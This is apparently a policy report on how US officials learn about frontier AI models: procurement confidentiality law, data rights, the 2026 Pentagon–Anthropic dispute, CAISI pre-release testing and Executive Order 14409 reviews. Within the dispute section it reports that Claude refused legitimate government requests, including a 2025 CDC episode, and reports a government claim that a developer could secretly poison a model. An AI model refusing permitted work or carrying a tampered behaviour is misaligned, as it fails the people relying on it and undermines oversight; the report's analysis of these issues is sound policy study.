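Suppose a developer tells the CDAO, in a briefing under its 2025 agreement, that a model due for release in four months completes 60% of a set of simulated network attacks, compared with 20% for the model now on sale. Staff who defend government networks could spend those four months repairing software if they knew. Whether the CDAO may tell them depends on its agreement with the developer and on several laws, most of which restrict disclosure rather than require it.

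### Confidentiality and the form of the warning

The parties to an other transaction agreement write their own confidentiality terms, but general laws, such as those on false statements and security, still apply (JD Supra, *Other Transaction Agreement*). Confidentiality terms often limit what the recipient may do with information as well as whom it may tell. If the Pentagon could use the developer's information only to carry out the project, it would be unclear whether US Cyber Command could reorder its repairs because of the test scores. A clause allowing use for any federal purpose would clearly permit this. The Intercept's account of the contracts doesn't describe these terms.

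The Trade Secrets Act applies whatever the parties negotiate. A federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets or other confidential business information without legal authority commits a crime and can go to prison for up to a year and lose their job. But the company can't sue under the Act, which also permits any disclosure that another law authorises. That may be why training slides from the Public Contracting Institute (2023) warn that the Act doesn't independently protect information under these agreements.

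Two other protections depend on whether the developer gave the warning while seeking an award. The Procurement Integrity Act, which covers prototype agreements, forbids officials from disclosing a company's bid or proposal before the award. Section 4021 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code shields proposals from Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) requests for five years, along with business plans and technical information that a company submits in confidence during a process that could lead to an award. The Department of Defense's *OT Guide* (2023) advises officials to have companies mark the plans and technical information as confidential.

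Both laws would apply to test scores that the developer put in a proposal for a production contract, but probably neither would apply if its engineers presented the same scores at a routine briefing under an existing agreement. A company could try to bring the briefing under section 4021 by calling it groundwork for a follow-on contract, since that section also covers awards made without competition.

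The government may classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, so a developer can generally publish its own test scores even after officials have heard them. But the Pentagon could classify an analysis that combined those scores with information about weaknesses in its own networks. Readers would then need a security clearance and a work-related need to see it, which would keep it from foreign governments but also from many of the people who maintain software at civilian agencies. If the analysis stayed unclassified, officials would probably treat it as controlled unclassified information, which they may share for a lawful government purpose unless a law or a marking restricts it.

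### Where the CDAO could send the warning

The CDAO could probably share the scores with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. Sharing information within the executive branch for official purposes doesn't normally violate the Trade Secrets Act, and the Procurement Integrity Act doesn't stop federal agencies from receiving it. The most likely obstacle is a confidentiality clause that restricts the scores to the Pentagon. The CDAO would then need the developer's consent, which the developer might readily give if someone thinks to ask. The same rules apply to sharing the scores with White House staff.

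By law, a Pentagon purchasing office can most easily share what it learns with other parts of the department, but the department doesn't always act as a single customer. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman said intelligence agencies such as the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, would need a further contract modification before they could use the company's services. That limit applies only to using the services, but a cautious official might extend it to briefings about them, even though the NSA would have more use than most for an early warning about network attacks.

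A congressional committee that asks for the warning has a strong claim to it, because neither FOIA nor the Procurement Integrity Act authorizes agencies to withhold information from Congress. The Justice Department has long held that an individual member who isn't acting for a committee has only the same rights under FOIA as anyone else. That position weakens letters such as Senator Warren's.

But a committee can't ask for a warning it doesn't know exists, and procurement law doesn't require the CDAO to report one unasked. The Pentagon must notify Congress about large agreements, but those notices don't cover what suppliers say in briefings. Congress has also required regular reports on prototype agreements. According to a note in the U.S. Code, these cover the participants, the payments, and each project's purpose and status.

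The CDAO may not tell a rival supplier what it has learned. An official who did so would risk prosecution under the Trade Secrets Act, and under the Procurement Integrity Act if the scores came from a pending proposal. Officials could also reveal the secret without naming the developer. If the CDAO asked its other suppliers whether they would have a model in four months that could complete 60% of the same attacks, they would guess that a competitor expected to have one. The Pentagon's planned working group with developers and cloud companies poses a similar problem, because the officials who know most about coming models may not be able to discuss them freely.

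The public would almost certainly not get the scores through FOIA before the release. Exemption 4, reprinted in a *Statutory Appendix* filed at the Supreme Court, covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information. Exemption 1 covers properly classified information. The Department of Justice's guide to exemption 4 cites a 2017 ruling that the raw materials used in a manufacturing process and a testing process were trade secrets. A developer could argue by analogy that training data are the raw material of a model.

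FOIA's exemptions generally allow an agency to withhold documents but don't require it to. However, the Trade Secrets Act forbids officials to release most of what exemption 4 covers unless another law authorises it, so the CDAO couldn't simply decide to publish the warning. Much of the need for secrecy would end when the developer released the model, and the developer might then publish the scores itself, but the four months would be over by then.

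### Rights to data, code and weights

A purchase can also bring the government technical material, such as code or manuals. Data rights determine whether the government may use, change or share that material. These rights are usually a licence rather than ownership, and they don't require the company to deliver the material. Unless the contract separately requires delivery, an agency with broad rights to a model's weights may never receive them to examine.

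| Type of purchase | Usual rights | Likely result for a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial product or service | Those in the seller's ordinary licence | Staff can use the model but don't get its weights, code or training data |
| Ordinary defence contract for new development | Broad if public money paid for everything, narrower with mixed funding, and narrowest if the company paid | Broad rights to tests or software that the government funded, but not to a model the developer had already trained |
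| Other transaction agreement | Whatever the parties negotiate | Anything from ordinary use to a copy of the weights |

An agency that pays to use a model buys answers from a finished product. The developer has already paid for the training, and it can sell the same service to thousands of customers without giving any of them the means to run the model themselves or rebuild it.

A customer's licence may even restrict attempts to work out what the developer hasn't disclosed. OpenAI's terms on GSA's schedule forbid customers to reverse-engineer the service or extract data from it in ways the service doesn't permit. An evaluator who sent thousands of queries to recover pieces of the training data could therefore breach those terms. But an earlier version of OpenAI's terms gave customers ownership of the answers they received. Under terms like these, an agency could probably send CAISI transcripts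 of its own tests, so officials can share their own findings more easily than what a developer tells them in confidence.

It is harder to say who should have rights to a model that the government pays to adapt. If the Pentagon paid for all the extra training that fitted a model to intelligence work, it would have a good claim to the training examples and test results. But the adapted weights started as the developer's own, and the developer would resist any claim to all of them. The parties can settle this in an other transaction agreement before the work begins.

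### The Pentagon's August 2025 guidance

The Pentagon has had trouble with weapons purchases when it left such questions until later. The Air Force wanted government depots to be able to maintain its C-17 transport aircraft, but it lacked the necessary rights to technical data, and some suppliers declined to provide the data. A 2006 GAO report, quoted in Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, described this case and urged the Pentagon to secure its rights early, when it had the most leverage.

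In April 2025 the Department of Defense issued its *Intellectual Property Guidebook for DoD Acquisition*. According to Trope, it replaced guidance from 2001 under which the department acquired only the rights it absolutely needed. A 15-page supplement on AI, issued in August, lists 12 possible objectives for an AI programme, including keeping a system running without depending on its maker, retraining the model on new data and moving it to other government systems. A programme that plans to retrain or move models should work out how to secure rights to "training data, model weights, and supporting documentation".

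Officials could use this material to examine a model in ways that a subscription doesn't allow. But the supplement is about maintaining and adapting a product, so a programme that obtained everything the supplement lists would still learn little about the developer's next model.

Trope, who writes for lawyers advising AI companies, objects that the supplement mentions retraining nine times without specifying whether the developer, the Pentagon or one of the developer's competitors would do it. The supplement also doesn't specify who controls the data that a model receives, although new data could change how the model behaves. Developers often keep their models as "black boxes" that customers can use but not look inside, and Trope expects many to decline to bid if the Pentagon wants to do as it likes with them. If the Pentagon buys AI as a service, it may be unable to alter the model unless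 the contract gives it remote access or entry to the building where the model runs.

Trope also infers that the Pentagon wants weights mainly to change what models do, because the supplement links weights to the ability to "modify the model's behavior". This inference goes further than the text, which also mentions maintenance. The objection about control is stronger, because negotiators can't write a workable licence to retrain a model until they know who will hold the weights and who will do the retraining.

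The supplement came too late for the four original frontier AI agreements, which the Pentagon had signed by mid-July, but the Pentagon could have followed its advice when amending them in 2026. By then the Pentagon also had a new manual on acquiring contractors' data, which covers both ordinary contracts and other transaction agreements, according to Burr & Forman's *DoD Updates Guidance on Acquisition of Contractor Technical Data*. Officials may still struggle to judge how much to pay for rights to weights or training data, since GAO reported that the Pentagon lacked enough expertise in valuing intellectual property and in financial analysis. The Pentagon agreed with all four of GAO's recommendations.

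### What Congress's auditors may examine

Under section 4022 of the U.S. Code, a prototype agreement that provides for total payments of more than $5 million must normally include an audit clause. The clause lets the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, examine the records of the parties and of anyone else who helps carry out the agreement. This right ends three years after the final payment.

It is unclear whether the four AI agreements exceed the threshold. Their ceilings are far above it, but the Pentagon's initial commitments are below it, and HigherGov lists even the potential value of OpenAI's agreement as under $2 million. The Department of Defense's *Transactions Other Than Contracts, Grants, or Cooperative Agreements for Prototype Projects* (2001), a rule on the same clause, also refers to agreements that "provide for total payments" above $5 million, which doesn't settle the question.

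The ceiling is probably the better measure, because the parties must decide whether to include the audit clause before anyone knows how much the Pentagon will spend. A company could still point out that section 4022 expressly includes "all options" when it sets approval levels by cost, but doesn't mention options in the audit provision. Cyber Command's separate agreement with OpenAI is below the threshold on either reading, since HigherGov (2025) puts its full value at $3.5 million.

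Even in a large agreement, the clause doesn't apply to a company that signed no other agreement in the previous year giving a government body audit access. AIQ Phase, the newly registered company behind xAI's award, may well have qualified for this exception. GAO could still have a right to examine xAI's own records if xAI took part in the work and didn't itself qualify.

If a company's only government agreements that year were other transactions or cooperative agreements, a type of federal research funding, GAO may examine only the types of records that the government could examine under those earlier agreements. The head of the contracting office can waive the clause in the public interest, but must first explain the decision to Congress and the Comptroller General.

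Section 4022 doesn't define "records". The audit law for ordinary defence contracts covers only records that directly pertain to the contract, but section 4022 has no such limit. Read literally, it would let GAO ask for a developer's training schedule or its plans to buy chips. The developer would surely object that its plans for a commercial model had nothing to do with the agreement, and it might have negotiated a narrower clause. GAO would have a much better claim to the slides from the four-month warning. It could request the Pentagon's copy under its general power to inspect agencies' records, even if the agreement had no audit clause.

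GAO's audit rights don't give the CDAO access to a company's files. The Pentagon has to negotiate its own access, and according to the Public Contracting Institute's slides, agencies may insist on the same access as the Comptroller General. An audit would probably come too late to help anyone prepare for a model due in four months.

### Why the warning may stay in one office

The officials who hear the warning probably work on deploying models. They have a 30-day deployment target, so they might respond to the test scores by reserving servers and scheduling a security review. Cyber Command's staff would have more reason to start repairing software, but they have their own agreement with OpenAI and may attend different meetings. GSA's contracting officers know about prices and terms, while the engineers who install models know how much computing power the models need. An analyst with access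 to all of this might recognise a major advance sooner than any one office could, but no procurement rule requires anyone to combine the information.

The warning could also disappear from the CDAO's own files. The Department of Defense's guide requires officials to upload the agreement to a Pentagon archive. It suggests keeping other papers, including market research, approvals, evidence of competition and proof that the prototype succeeded, but doesn't mention forecasts of future models. General rules on federal records might require officials to keep the slides, but a colleague in another office might still not know they existed.

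Officials also risk more by sharing what they learn than by keeping it to themselves. An official who tells the wrong person about a developer's plans may be prosecuted, but probably breaks no rule by filing the slides and telling nobody. A careful official would ask a lawyer first, and the lawyer would check the confidentiality clause and might have to seek the developer's consent. The model would be getting closer to release during this review.

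The Pentagon could avoid much of this delay by negotiating a clause that lets it share security warnings with named federal offices, and by making one official responsible for passing them on. Its guide tells officials not to merely copy earlier agreements, so they can draft a new clause. Developers might accept this if the clause also limited what the other offices could do with a warning. Without that limit, a company that expected its disclosures to delay a release would probably disclose less at the next briefing.

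## What happened to access when the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

Before 2026 the military had more experience with Anthropic's Claude than with any other frontier model. Defence and intelligence agencies began using it in 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon ran Claude Gov, the version for national security work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Officials vetted the company for 18 months before clearing it to support top secret projects. In February 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out publicly, and agencies across the government began removing Claude within hours. What officials could still find out about Anthropic's models after that is the best available evidence of whether the government keeps the insight it gains by buying a model after a dispute with the developer.

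### Anthropic's two exceptions

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told the company to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". In his January strategy, Hegseth extended this demand to every AI contract. Anthropic's terms for the military were already looser than its commercial ones and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. The company agreed to remove most of the remaining limits but kept two, which barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks a target without a human decision.

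Between December and March, Dario Amodei defended these exceptions in emails to Emil Michael, largely on technical grounds. Anthropic didn't think Claude could yet control an autonomous weapon reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. It also thought officials using Claude for surveillance might collect more about Americans than they intended. Amodei wrote on 15 January that the proposed limits reflected the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes".

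An email like this helps officials answer the second of the six questions, how a model fails. The Pentagon's 2025 agreement called for forecasts of risk, and here Anthropic warned about one of the most dangerous uses of its own product. But it made a demand along with the warning, and also maintained that giving way would "contradict our deeply held values". Officials could reasonably wonder how much of the warning was based on engineering rather than principle.

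Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February.

The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

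### The agreement OpenAI reached instead

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, after only a few days of negotiation. According to Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Anthropic wanted explicit bans that it could enforce, while OpenAI accepted "any lawful use" and tied its limits on surveillance and weapons to existing laws and Pentagon policies, which the Pentagon itself interprets. If OpenAI and the Pentagon disagreed about what those laws allow, OpenAI could probably get a ruling only months or years after the contested use.

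The amendment that OpenAI announced by 2 March, after a public backlash, has a similar weakness because it prohibits using the system "intentionally" for domestic surveillance. If an analyst ran a broad search for foreign agents and the model also returned detailed profiles of Americans, the Pentagon could argue that nobody intended to monitor them. Tillipman warns that this one word could make the prohibition ineffective unless the contract defines domestic surveillance.

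OpenAI kept a technical role that Anthropic never had, through the safeguards it runs on its classified system. On the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic only supplied the model. It couldn't see the military's prompts, change the model or switch it off, and the government no longer disputes this in the California case. By switching to OpenAI, the Pentagon therefore took on a supplier with some power to interfere with a running system, and gained more regular contact with its supplier's engineers.

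Tillipman notes that nobody has settled what happens if OpenAI's safeguards block something lawful. Sam Altman told employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions", and predicted that at least one competitor, presumably xAI, would offer to do whatever the government wanted. A company that expects a competitor to make that offer has less reason to tell the customer what its model shouldn't do.

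### Two designations under two laws

On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic under two separate laws, and the company challenged each designation in a different court.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the Pentagon can shut the company out of | Work on national security systems | Information technology contracts and subcontracts more broadly |
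| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Result | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the first designation on 26 March, along with the president's order and Hegseth's announcement. In August she ruled that all three were illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, and that the company should have had a chance to respond beforehand. She also found that section 3252 is aimed at covert sabotage and doesn't apply to a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. By then the government had conceded that no law supported Hegseth's ban on contractors' other dealings with Anthropic.

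The government's case rested on a four-page memo by Michael, who was also negotiating with Anthropic. He warned that the company could disable Claude during an operation. When Anthropic showed that it had no such access, government lawyers argued instead that it might secretly "poison" a future version.

But the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test every new Claude model before using it, with prompts that imitate the intended work. They compare the answers with earlier results and with what people would say. Lin found nothing in the file behind the designation to explain why those tests would miss a tampered model. The Pentagon apparently made the decision without using its own evidence about Claude, which was perhaps the most useful thing it had gained as a customer. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very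 close here."

The Washington appeals court was more sympathetic to the Pentagon. On 8 April it declined to suspend the second designation while it considered the case, citing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company during an active war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit case *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) gives three main reasons for upholding it: Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, those restrictions had more than once stopped government users from getting work done, and a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had left the Pentagon "uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed and intended".

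None of these reasons depends on Anthropic being hostile or having access to a running system. Section 4713 covers, among other things, the risk that any person may "manipulate the design" of a product to deny or disrupt its use. If a planner asked Claude to help prepare a raid, it might refuse because of values it acquired in training. Anthropic would have shaped that refusal months earlier, without needing to touch the system that day. On the majority's reasoning, a developer's ability to influence how its model behaves can itself be a security risk.

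Developers commonly train their models to refuse some requests, so this reasoning could also apply to the Pentagon's other suppliers. The majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulation. In practice, whether a supplier is designated may depend on whether it accepts the Pentagon's terms.

The evidence about past refusals is also weaker than it sounds. In the California case, the government's lawyers relied heavily on a 2025 episode in which Claude refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked to fix the problem once it learned of the refusals, and Lin found no sign that the agency was dissatisfied with the result.

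Judge Karen Henderson dissented from the September ruling. At the hearing in May, she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its decision, although Congress's own words suggest that it had different threats in mind.

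The second designation stands for now. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the court had not announced a decision by 20 November. Writing that day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

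### Which access ended and which continued

The California court's findings and Michael's remarks to Vincent in September make it possible to date most of the changes.

| Access | What happened | When |
|---|---|---|
| Claude on USAi, GSA's AI service for agencies | GSA suspended it | 27 February 2026 |
| Claude at the government's personnel office, the Treasury, Veterans Affairs and other agencies | Each blocked it or began removing it | 27 February to early March |
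| Work using Claude at the National Nuclear Security Administration | The agency paused it and sent Anthropic stop-work orders | Early March |
| Claude on Pentagon systems | The Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days | 5 March |
| Claude on classified networks | About 90% of the work had moved to other models, with the rest due by the end of the month | 10 September |
| Advance briefings on Mythos, Anthropic's new model | Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies | Before outside access began in April |
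| Use of Mythos | The NSA and NASA reportedly began using it | April |
| Anthropic's public model cards | Officials could still read them | Throughout |

The Pentagon keeps its old test results and any records of how staff used Claude, which show how earlier models behaved. Anthropic can't update a deployed model as it would ordinary software, so it has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon tests before use. If the Pentagon no longer installs new versions, it has no reason to run those tests, and its knowledge of Claude becomes more outdated with each release. It also loses the exchanges in which Anthropic's staff responded to its feedback.

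Much of the Pentagon's operational experience with Claude had come through Palantir's Maven system rather than through the 2025 agreement that required briefings and forecasts. Michael said in September that Maven's work had moved to other models "months ago". The Pentagon therefore stopped learning how Claude handled intelligence and targeting well before it finished moving all its work off Claude.

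The status of the 2025 agreement is less clear. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic in March, but in the California case the government's lawyers argued that the company's federal contracts hadn't yet been terminated. The agreement may therefore still formally exist. Even so, Anthropic's engineers would have little reason to prepare a frank risk forecast for a customer that was removing their product, and officials planning that removal would have little reason to ask for one.

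Contractors' knowledge matters too, because they build many of the military systems that use AI. The Justice Department told the California court that the section 3252 designation would not stop contractors from using Claude for other customers, or even as a general tool for writing military software, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, from the law firm Wiley. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that after the September ruling on the other designation, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors assess whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely. A contractor that dropped them would have less first-hand knowledge of Claude to pass on to officials.

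### Why Anthropic kept briefing the government

Anthropic announced on 7 April that it would make Mythos available for defensive cybersecurity work. It had already briefed senior officials at several agencies before giving anyone outside the company access. Officials therefore learned about a new model early, which was the purpose of the forecasting task in the 2025 contracts, even though Anthropic was suing the government. On 17 April Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos. The Office of Management and Budget was reportedly preparing procedures for agencies to use it. The NSA reportedly did use it, although its parent department had called Anthropic a security risk.

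The account of the briefings comes from an Anthropic executive's sworn statement, and the government offered no evidence against it. The reports about the NSA, NASA and the budget office come from the press, so they are less certain.

The courts helped keep this access open. Lin's injunction suspended the president's order 12 days before Anthropic announced the Mythos programme, so civilian agencies were legally free to use the model. If the order had remained in force, they could still have been briefed on the model, but trying it would have violated the order.

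Anthropic also had its own reasons to cooperate. It needed government help to get the software flaws that Mythos found repaired, and it offered some of its work on critical software to national security customers for free. Its cooperation also helped in court, where Lin cited the Mythos talks as evidence that officials didn't really regard the company as a saboteur. A developer with a less alarming model and no lawsuit might have stopped talking to the government.

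Learning about Mythos early helped officials with the first question, what a released model can do, and the third, what is coming next. They may have learned more in private, but the court's findings don't mention any disclosure about current training runs, computing power or Anthropic's own use of unreleased models.

CAISI's voluntary testing agreements didn't depend on the Pentagon contract or the GSA deal, so losing those purchases wouldn't have ended its tests. But the presidential order might have interrupted the tests in March, because other Commerce Department offices removed Anthropic's products from their systems early that month.

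### The risk that suppliers will say less

Other developers have reason to be more guarded after this dispute. In his memo, Michael held it against Anthropic that its leaders had "questioned the use of their technology" during active operations. He was apparently referring to the company's question to Palantir about the Venezuela operation, although Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use.

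Openness about training also carried a risk, because it gave the Pentagon more material to use against Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit's majority drew on statements by Amodei and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, about how the company trains Claude to follow a written set of principles. It then upheld the designation, relying on the restrictions built into Claude.

Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told the California court that the government's actions could "chill open deliberation" about AI's dangers. Trade associations said their members feared similar treatment without warning. Anthropic also argues in its request for a rehearing that companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

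These are mostly predictions by people with an interest in the outcome. No developer has publicly admitted to withholding a warning from the Pentagon because of the dispute, but officials probably wouldn't know if a warning had been withheld. Anthropic's Mythos briefings are evidence that harsh treatment needn't end cooperation. But Anthropic had already lost the Pentagon's trust, and a supplier with a contract to protect might be more reluctant to report that its model performs badly at something the military wants to do.

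### The freedom to leave a supplier

The Pentagon also has a good case for being able to drop a supplier. Commanders can't plan an operation around a model if they don't know whether it will refuse part of the work. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that commanders had become so dependent on Claude that, if Anthropic withdrew it, the administration would use government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready. That dependence makes it hard for the Pentagon to negotiate freely. Michael told reporters in September that, whatever the merits of the dispute, it had been a mistake to be "solely reliant on one model", because the leading company may change every month.

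Even the California ruling left the Pentagon free to choose its AI supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch to another. By May 2026, the Pentagon had agreements covering eight companies, so it could replace Claude for most purposes.

But a supplier's software is much easier to replace than its warnings about what it is developing. ChatGPT can summarise intelligence reports in Claude's place, but OpenAI's engineers can't brief the Pentagon on what Anthropic is training. If the leading company changes as often as Michael believes, officials can't know in advance whose briefing they will need most. In April 2026 they most needed Anthropic's, less than two months after Hegseth announced that the department's relationship with the company was "permanently altered".

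The Pentagon could have cut ties with Anthropic while doing less damage to what it learns from suppliers. Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, points out that it used a rarely invoked law instead of winding down the relationship through ordinary procurement. Ending the contract would still have meant losing the briefings and the right to test new Claude models on its own systems, but other suppliers would have had much less reason to fear that they could lose the rest of their business over an awkward question or an unwelcome warning. As Claude leaves the Pentagon's networks, officials there who want early news of Anthropic's next model depend mainly on what the company volunteers.

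## Voluntary government review of models before release

Developers also show the government new models without a purchase. Since 2024, some have let federal evaluators test their models before release. In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to add a partly classified review for models that are especially good at attacking computer systems. Both arrangements are voluntary and can give officials access to a working model before any ordinary customer has it.

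### CAISI's testing agreements

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, runs the older arrangement. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements in August 2024. The agreements gave the department access to major new models before and after release but had no provisions for informing the public about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the first two to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology.

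By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed, which purchasers seldom get. If a commercial model refuses a Pentagon employee's request to write an attack on a computer network, the employee doesn't learn whether the model is capable of writing one, but a CAISI evaluator can find out by testing a version without those safeguards.

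The agreements allow testing in classified settings. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and they give CAISI feedback through its TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists from across the government. CAISI's findings therefore have an established route to other offices, whereas a warning given to a Pentagon purchasing office may not reach anyone else.

Meta was the most prominent American developer missing from the agreements. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, accuses the administration of punishing companies that don't comply with its requests and "pressuring others to join". Meta was an obvious target for such pressure, and by August it was attending White House meetings about the new review.

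### The steps in Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos. An earlier draft would have given officials 90 days with each model. Trump delayed signing it after industry objections, and the final version cut the period to 30 days, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site.

The order's text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a process with five steps:

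1. Officials develop classified tests of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold.
2. A developer asks the government whether a model "under development" meets it.
3. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials. A model that meets the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model".
4. The developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners".
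5. The developer and the government together choose these partners, which get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure such as banks and power companies.

The developer can decline at any step. The order says that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing a model. Officials who find something alarming during the 30 days can ask the developer to delay the release, but the order gives them no power to require a delay.

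The NSA director's role has drawn criticism. Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, notes that an intelligence agency makes the final decision, not a civilian body such as NIST. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director both sets the standard and applies it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the evaluation standards. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on developers' money. However, adding them would take time, and 30 days is already short for testing a new model thoroughly.

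The NSA has specialists in breaking into networks and holds secret knowledge of how adversaries do it. Keeping the tests classified also makes it harder for developers to train their models on the questions. Someone outside the NSA with a security clearance could still check its work.

### The unpublished framework of August 2026

The order gave officials 60 days to design the process. On 3 August a White House official told Reuters that the administration had settled the details of the tests, but did not immediately explain what they would measure or how officials would report the results (Rozen (2026), *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The next day the White House went through the framework with a small group of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Axios reports that the companies could not scan or photograph the document,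 so they have had to work largely from memory.

Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from people briefed on those meetings. According to Axios and Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*:

- it covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps, if they are state of the art and pose national security risks, but it defines neither condition clearly;
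- it leaves out open-weight models;
- officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, instead of early versions;
- during the review the models stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them;
- officials from several agencies carry out the review.

One person told Axios that the definition of a covered model amounts to the government telling companies "you know what I mean". A developer acting in good faith could easily disagree with the NSA about whether a model is covered. The framework's exclusion of open-weight models is a more serious gap, because early warning is most valuable for them. A developer can withdraw a closed model that turns out to be dangerous, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

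The White House has not explained why it is keeping the framework private. The order requires the cyber tests to be secret but neither requires nor forbids publication of the rest. Semafor reports that officials had told companies about plans for a public event to promote the framework. It also reports industry concern that firms left out of the briefings won't volunteer for a review they know little about.

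Pressure to publish the framework grew in September. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, released a coalition letter asking Trump to make it public (ARI, 2026). Another group, Protect Democracy, sued for records and received 132 pages, which revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders didn't know about it, including which models it covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

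### Whether the review amounts to licensing

Adam Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, argues that the government now controls releases in practice. He bases this mainly on two events in June.

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, so the company switched the models off for everyone (Fortune, 2026). The government did not publish the directive, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

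OpenAI had planned to open its GPT-5.6 models to everyone two weeks later, and had already shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities. At the government's request, it instead released the models only to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to officials. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

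Conner concedes that no single step creates a licensing system and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that the administration acted without explicit authority from Congress, public criteria or a clear way to appeal. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also calls the result "de facto licensing". Lee (2026) had reached the same conclusion by the end of June in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*.

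The description fits what happened in June, when one company withdrew its models under a government order and another waited 12 days for approval. But both events came before officials had finished the framework, so they are weaker evidence of how the review has worked since August. They are also consistent with the wording of Executive Order 14409, which doesn't itself authorise licensing but leaves agencies' other legal powers intact. An official who learns something worrying in a review therefore can't use the executive order to stop the release, but can alert the Commerce Department, which may be able to stop it.

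That possibility gives developers a strong reason to answer officials' questions, and also a reason to wait until a model is finished before showing it to anyone who might delay its release.

### The September accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a two-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", the term Trump now prefers for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

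- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

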